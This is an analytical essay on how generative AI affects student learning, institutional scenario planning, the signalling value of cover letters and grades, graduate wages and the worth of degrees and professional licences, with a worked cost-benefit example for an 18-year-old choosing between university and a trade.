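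Incentives may explain much of the disagreement. The Middlebury students knew they would be tested and that their pay depended on how well they did. Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same, and participants could get the right answer by typing a single word. In their second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. At Middlebury, 61% of the AI users worked with it as a tutor, and only 9% mainly had it write for them. A week later, the essays of that 9% no longer showed an advantage. People in both studies chose how to use AI, so some of these differences may be due to who they were rather than how they used it.

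Contractor and Reyes also gave everyone the same amount of time. Outside a laboratory, students can use AI to finish early. On one task in the programming study, students with AI took 5.9 minutes, compared with 11.4 minutes for those without it. If students spend the saved time on something else, AI could reduce learning even though it makes each minute of study more productive.

According to FE News' *The Schools White Paper Just Showed Us Where AI Policy Is Heading*, the government in England now makes a different distinction, between general-purpose AI, which often has bad effects because it gives students the answers, and systems designed for teaching. The Middlebury students used ordinary ChatGPT and still learned more, so how teachers set and mark the work probably matters at least as much as the product.

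None of these experiments lasted more than a few weeks, so they tell us little about the effects of four years of AI use. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of relying on AI during practice tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to elite contests. This is a correlation, and the elite users may have been people who would have learned well anyway.

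### What losing access would reveal

If AI progress stalled, students would still have the tools they had learned on, so gaps in their own skills could stay hidden for years, but a sudden loss of access would expose them. The experiment by Liu and colleagues created such a loss on a small scale. People who had done better with AI did worse than the others after it was removed.

Good work done with AI can be a poor guide to what someone can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Some graduates suspect that their own work depends on AI. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, one said it sometimes feels as though "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well".

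If a restriction left older models available, it would do less damage and would affect the hardest tasks, which those models could not do. Someone who had learned to check facts and plan an essay would notice little, but a programmer who had relied on the newest model to design whole systems might be stuck.

One supervised task without AI each term would show schools, before any restriction, which skills students have and which they rely on AI for. The planned GCSE reforms cut the time pupils spend in exams by 2.5 to 3 hours on average, which leaves slightly less of this evidence. England's exam regulator is consulting on how to assess the new GCSEs (Ofqual, 2026), so it could still ask for work done without AI elsewhere in a course.

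### How institutions have used AI scenarios

Education planners have begun to use scenarios, mostly in workshops. Ransom (2025), in *AI in Higher Education Webinar Series*, showed university staff the five scenarios from the British government's earlier set, including "AI disappoints", and asked them which was most likely, which they hoped for and which their university should prepare for. Asking these questions separately is sensible because people easily confuse what they want with what they expect.

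If AI progress stalled now, existing models would still be able to write a passable essay and complete most programming assignments in 2030. A stall would therefore not vindicate universities that had changed little, which are presumably the "vindicated sector" mentioned in the slides for "AI disappoints".

Gatsby's *Generative AI in further education* (2025) reports on workshops with staff at English colleges and includes a scenario for how one college might reorganise by 2030. Rahman and Freeman's *Artificial Intelligence and Education Systems in 2035* (2025) presents five scenarios for school systems in low- and middle-income countries. The UK government's *AI skills for life and work stakeholder engagement report* examines what governments, employers and training providers should do under possible futures. Participants wanted more training but were unsure who should provide it.

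Planners can also leave AI off the agenda. In June 2026, 24 people from Scottish colleges, government, trade unions and other bodies met to discuss the future of the college sector. AI was not among the 15 trends the organisers had chosen from a list of 60, so participants raised it themselves. Colleges Scotland's *Futures Exercise Report* (2026) records that they considered financial pressure the most important and most certain influence on colleges. A college that is short of money will find it hard to prepare for any scenario, so cheap measures such as changing assignments make more sense than new buildings.

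### General education, redesign or shorter courses

People who want to *preserve a general education* argue that nobody can predict which specific skills will last. The UK government wants every pupil to have a broad, knowledge-rich curriculum up to 16. Education Futures proposes protecting the conditions in which people can think and judge when predictions fail. A general education is the safest choice for young pupils, because reading, mathematics and science are useful in every scenario, but it is less satisfying for a 20-year-old who needs a job in two years.

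Others would redesign education around AI. They can point to a survey, cited in *A horizon scan of AI and Higher Education*, in which most senior academic leaders in the United States thought their institutions were not preparing students adequately. Only 42% of British students thought staff were well equipped to help them with AI. But a thorough redesign works best if AI progress plateaus, because students will then find the tools they learned still in use at work. If progress continues, the new course may be out of date before its first students graduate, and a restriction could take away the tools it depends on.

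The third proposal is to *shorten courses and spread them over a lifetime*. Participants in the Scottish workshop expected more modular study, with people moving in and out of education. A student who takes a two-year course in 2026 can choose the next one in 2028, perhaps with a better idea of whether chips or money are running short. But public retraining programmes have a poor record, and adults with children and rent to pay can't easily return to college. Employers may also value several short courses less than a degree. If AI progress stalled, long specialised training would be a better investment, because its content would stay current.

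General education makes the most sense in the years when decisions last longest, with shorter courses for the specialised training that follows. A university could get some of the same flexibility in a four-year degree by leaving much of the final year's content undecided until students reach their third year. Nursing and electrical programmes have less room for this because students need long supervised practice before they should work alone.

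## What degrees and other credentials would be worth

A credential can raise someone's pay in three ways. The course may teach useful skills, which economists call *human capital*. Employers may treat the certificate as evidence of an ability they can't observe directly, which is called *signalling*. Some credentials also give legal permission to do a job, as a nursing licence does. Someone who attended every law school class without enrolling would gain the skills, but not the signal or the right to practise.

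Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast two models of education. In the human capital model, education is an investment that makes a person more productive. In the signalling model, people who spend many years in education may only be showing that they were already productive. Both models predict that graduates earn more, so pay alone can't show which is right, and most degrees probably both raise productivity and signal it. The distinction matters because AI can destroy a signal without making the underlying skill any less useful.

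### Why a signal must cost able people less

Spence (1973) pointed out in *Job Market Signaling* that a signal can separate applicants only if the more productive ones can acquire it with less money, time or effort. If it takes everyone the same amount, everyone makes the same choice and employers learn nothing from it.

In Spence's example, a Group I worker produces 1 unit of value and a Group II worker produces 2, whatever their education. Reaching education level *y* costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a standard *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

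Reaching the standard therefore raises pay by 1. Group I will not reach it if doing so costs them more than 1, so *y*\* must be above 1. Group II will reach it if *y*\*/2 is less than 1, so *y*\* must be below 2. Any standard between 1 and 2 separates the groups. The table starts from a standard of 1.5 and shows what happens when AI makes the work cheaper.

| | Cost to Group I | Cost to Group II | Who reaches the standard |
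|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, standard of 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Group II only |
| AI cuts all costs by 90%, standard of 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | Everyone |
| AI cuts all costs by 90%, standard of 15 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Group II only |
| AI does the work for a flat 0.1, any standard | 0.1 | 0.1 | Everyone |

If AI cuts the effort a task takes to a tenth for everyone, employers can restore the signal by demanding ten times as much work. This might succeed with a programming project, which can grow from a short exercise into a complete application. It will fail with a cover letter, because there is a limit to how well a letter can fit a job. And if AI does the whole task for anyone at the same price, no standard can separate stronger applicants from weaker ones.

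Losing the signal does not necessarily hurt able workers. If the able and less able groups are the same size and employers can't tell them apart, everyone earns the average, 1.5. With the signal, able workers earned 2 but paid 0.75 for it, which left 1.25. Spence noted that signalling can leave both groups worse off than no signalling. But without the signal, employers will sometimes give the hardest jobs to the wrong people, a real loss that the example leaves out.

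### What AI did to job applications

Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, provides the best evidence so far. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to measure how closely each application for a coding job was tailored to it. Before language models were common, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

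Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market based on Spence's idea and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell 5%. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had little besides price to compare.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened on the same site after 19 April 2023, when it introduced a button that writes the cover letter. Only workers on certain paid plans had the button, so the economists could compare them with the rest. Their data cover 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs over eight months. The tool improved the tailoring of letters by 1.31 standard deviations and helped weak writers most. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from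 the employer fell by 52%. The fall began in the first month and also affected letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which letters had been written with it.

Employers looked instead to workers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the site. The correlation between these scores and employers' replies rose by 22%. This favours established workers over newcomers, who have no score. It may not help employers much, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

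The real market did better than the simulated one. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs. One reason may be that the simulation removes the signal completely, while the tool only halved its value. Eight months may also be too short for employers to notice that they are hiring worse people. Effort also still mattered, since workers who spent longer editing the AI's draft were more likely to get an offer.

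AI doesn't always make applications less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) presents a model in which giving applicants AI can raise or lower how many mistakes an evaluator makes. Mistakes might fall if, for example, poor English had been hiding good engineers' skill. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued excellent human-written letters more highly.

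Cover letters would not regain their old value to employers if AI progress stalled or frontier models were restricted. The AI cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com dates from 2023, and open-weight models can now do the same job. A stall would at least give employers time to find a replacement that today's AI can't fake.

### Coursework and grades

A university grade combines many pieces of work, some supervised and some done at home. The unsupervised part could be badly misleading. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the people with AI would have earned higher marks than the others on the first set of problems, but they did worse once they lost access to it.

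How much less a grade reveals about ability depends on what AI does to the spread of marks. Suppose a grade is the average of an exam mark and a coursework mark, and that half the variation in each mark reflects ability and half is random noise. The correlation between grade and ability is then 0.82. If AI gives everyone the same coursework mark, only the exam separates students, and the correlation falls to 0.71. If coursework marks vary as much as before but are unrelated to ability, it falls to 0.5. Grades are therefore less misleading in a course where everyone gets an A for homework than in one where homework marks depend on who used the best model.

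Employers could give their own tests instead of relying on grades. Large firms can afford this more easily than small ones, which may go on relying on the name of the university, since it selected its students before they did any coursework. A degree could therefore keep much of its value as a signal for a few years, even if nobody trusted the grades. That would not last if universities admitted students based on essays written by AI.

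### How theoretical computer science responded

Researchers in theoretical computer science have traditionally built careers on proofs, which took months of hard thinking and were easy to attribute to their authors. In 2026 AI began to produce proofs of major results. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665, though the new rules limit each author to five.

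The committee lets both authors and reviewers use AI, but it makes submissions public under the authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. The video is meant to restore the difference in effort that Spence's theory relies on, because someone who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't would first have to learn it.

Hiring committees have a similar problem, because a long list of publications no longer shows years of successful work. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty under which committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them. Using AI to write more papers than that would not help a candidate.

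These repairs have limits. A candidate can recite a script written by AI, so live questions are a better test than a recording. Both measures also test whether researchers understand a result, not whether they can discover one. Understanding may be the right thing to test if AI makes most discoveries. If progress stalled, though, departments would still want people who could find what the models had missed, and three well-explained papers might not identify them. The proposal also makes papers from before July 2026 more valuable, which helps older researchers much as reputation scores helped established freelancers.

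### What graduates earn and how many find work

The *college wage premium* is the percentage by which graduates earn more than people without a degree. It rose from about 51% in 1979 to 87% in 2022, then fell to 78% in 2026, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion* (2026), which reports on a working paper by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín. From 2022 to 2026, graduates' hourly pay fell about 2% after inflation, while other workers' pay rose 3.3%.

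AI may explain part of the fall in the college wage premium. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), links pay to an index of AI exposure, meaning how much of each occupation's work a language model could speed up. Graduates' jobs score 0.473 on average and non-graduates' jobs score 0.302, a gap of 0.171. By 2026, going from no exposure to full exposure was associated with a fall of 0.086 in log wages. Multiplying that fall by the gap gives about 0.015, a little under 30% of the premium's total fall of 0.051 in log wages.

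This is a correlation, and even if AI caused all of that part of the fall, most of the fall would remain unexplained. The economist who posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution did not think AI was driving the change. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) also points out that the premium had stopped rising before 2022. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* describes evidence that graduates became more plentiful and that employers' demand for them weakened.

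AI may lower new graduates' wages more than it lowers wages on average. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) compare occupations at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure to AI. Wages in the more exposed occupations fell 4.9% relative to the others, while starting wages fell 10.76%. They found no detectable change in employment.

According to New York Fed figures in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), unemployment among recent graduates (aged 22 to 27) was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026. That was the lowest rate in more than a year, but higher than the 3.6% recorded in March 2019. Of the recent graduates with jobs, 42.5% were *underemployed*, working in occupations that don't usually require a degree. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) reports that recent graduates lost their advantage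 over the average worker in early 2019, before ChatGPT and the pandemic.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a sudden change in recent graduates' unemployment in June to August 2026, when the first class to graduate into widespread workplace use of AI was searching for jobs. They found no unusual rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. The unemployment rate can show no unusual rise even if young people are doing worse in the occupations most exposed to AI, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop is not unemployed.

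The effect of a stall on the skill premium is hard to predict. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, find that new technologies require skilled workers at first, but less so as they age. In their model, a burst of new technology from the 1970s raised the premium by 32%, and the gain began to reverse in the 2010s as new technology arrived more slowly. If AI followed this pattern, a stall would lower graduates' premium. But the premium has fallen while AI has improved quickly, which suggests that AI replaces some of the skills that earlier technologies made more valuable.

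### A degree or immediate work

In this example, an 18-year-old American chooses between taking a four-year degree followed by an office job and starting work in a trade now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings* (2026) gives median pay of $993 a week for full-time workers with only a high-school diploma and $1,602 for those with only a bachelor's degree, 61% more. These medians cover people aged 25 and over, so the example uses the lower quartile for high-school graduates, $747 a week, as a beginner's pay from 18 to 21. For fees and other direct costs, it uses $39,547, the average federal student debt given by The College Investor.

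At 3% interest after inflation, the lost wages and direct costs come to about $187,000, valued at age 18. Median high-school pay from 22 to 64 is worth about $1,133,000 on the same basis. If the degree raises pay by a proportion *p*, it is worth

$1,133,000 × *p* − $187,000,

which is positive when *p* is above about 16%.

The full 61% would be too high for *p*, because many people who go to university would have earned more than average anyway. A study cited in *Practice Makes Perfect* followed American workers to age 60 and found a premium of 27% at age 25 that grew to 60% at 55, mainly because graduates moved into professions where experience pays more. For a stall, the example assumes 40% at every age. The degree then pays for itself at about age 34, the age the College Board's *Education Pays* (2026) gives for a typical graduate.

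The model by Korinek and colleagues provides a rough guide to wages if AI progress continues. In its extreme scenario, AI makes wages for office and professional work 11.5% lower than they would be without it, and other wages 33.6% higher. Graduates who would otherwise earn 40% more than tradespeople would then earn 7% less, since 1.40 × 0.885 / 1.336 is about 0.93. In the substantial scenario, the premium falls only to 32%. A restriction is likely to delay such changes, so the example keeps the premium at 40% for ten years after graduation and then lets it fall to −7%.

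| Future | Premium | Value of the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | 40% | +$267,000 |
| Restriction, then extreme effects | 40% for ten years, then −7% | −$76,000 |
| Continued progress, extreme effects | −7% | −$266,000 |
| Continued progress, substantial effects | 32% | +$176,000 |

Suppose a restriction has a 10% chance, and the rest is divided between a stall and continued progress with extreme effects. If *q* is the probability of continued progress, the choice flips when

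(0.9 − *q*) × 267 − 0.1 × 76 − *q* × 266 = 0,

or at *q* = 44%. Above that, the student should start work. With substantial effects, the degree is the better choice however likely continued progress is.

How progress affects office pay therefore matters more than whether progress continues. If a stall and a restriction each have a 10% chance, continued progress has an 80% chance, and the student's choice changes once they think the extreme effects are about 45% likely under continued progress. A student who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts could easily put the likelihood above 45%, while one who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that institutions will set the pace of change would probably put it lower.

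| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| The alternative is an office or sales job, not a trade | AI affects both careers alike, so the degree pays in every row |
| The degree causes the whole 61% premium | The flip moves from 44% to about 76% |
| Interest is 6% instead of 3% | The degree must raise pay by 27% instead of 16% |
| The degree is free | The degree must still raise pay by 13%, because lost wages are most of the cost |

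The result depends most on the comparison with a trade, which assumes that robots remain poor at physical work. If they caught up, tradespeople would lose their advantage too, although the graduate would still have paid for the degree. In this example, a restriction would have to protect the premium for about 15 years after graduation for the degree to break even.

Returns also vary widely around the median. A graduate who ends up permanently in a job that doesn't need a degree may earn less than 16% extra, and would then lose money on the degree even if AI progress stalled. So would many students who drop out.

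The student can also wait a year. In a stall, this costs about $24,000, because the student earns a year of beginner's pay instead of a year of graduate pay. Waiting is worth it if there is more than about a 9% chance that a year's news about AI would prevent the $266,000 mistake, although some people who put off university never go.

### Whether a licence is safer

A licence looks like the safest credential because its value comes from a legal requirement. If the law requires a qualified person to sign off a building's wiring or prescribe a drug, better AI does not by itself change that. A licensing exam sat under supervision also still works as a signal of ability, since able candidates need less effort to pass it.

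A rule that a licensed professional must sign the work protects only the signing, which may be a small part of the job. Suppose a lawyer takes 50 minutes to draft a contract and 10 to check and sign it. If AI does the drafting, the same lawyer can complete six times as many contracts. Unless clients want that many, the profession needs fewer lawyers, even though every contract still needs a lawyer's signature. Nurses and electricians are in a stronger position, because the law restricts who may do their work and most of it is physical.

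The rules can also change. The Administration of Justice Act 1985 ended English solicitors' monopoly on conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property, by creating a new profession of licensed conveyancers. A legislature could similarly let a technician with a year's training supervise AI doing work that now needs a doctor or lawyer. If the chance of such a change were 3% a year, it would be 26% over ten years and 70% over a 40-year career.

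The chance that licensing rules would be relaxed varies between scenarios. In a stall, AI would keep making much the same mistakes, and few politicians would want to remove the human check. Under a restriction, the best systems might not be available to replace anyone. If progress continued, patients and clients would see a growing gap between the price of a licensed professional and that of an equally accurate AI system. Pressure to relax the rules would be strongest in this scenario, which is also where graduates would most need the protection.

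Professions can resist changes to licensing rules for a long time, and people who already hold a licence often keep their rights when the rules change. A student who starts long medical or legal training in 2026 doesn't have that protection yet, and the rules could change before they qualify. This risk is smaller where a shorter qualification lets someone start practising early and add further licences later, as many nurses do.
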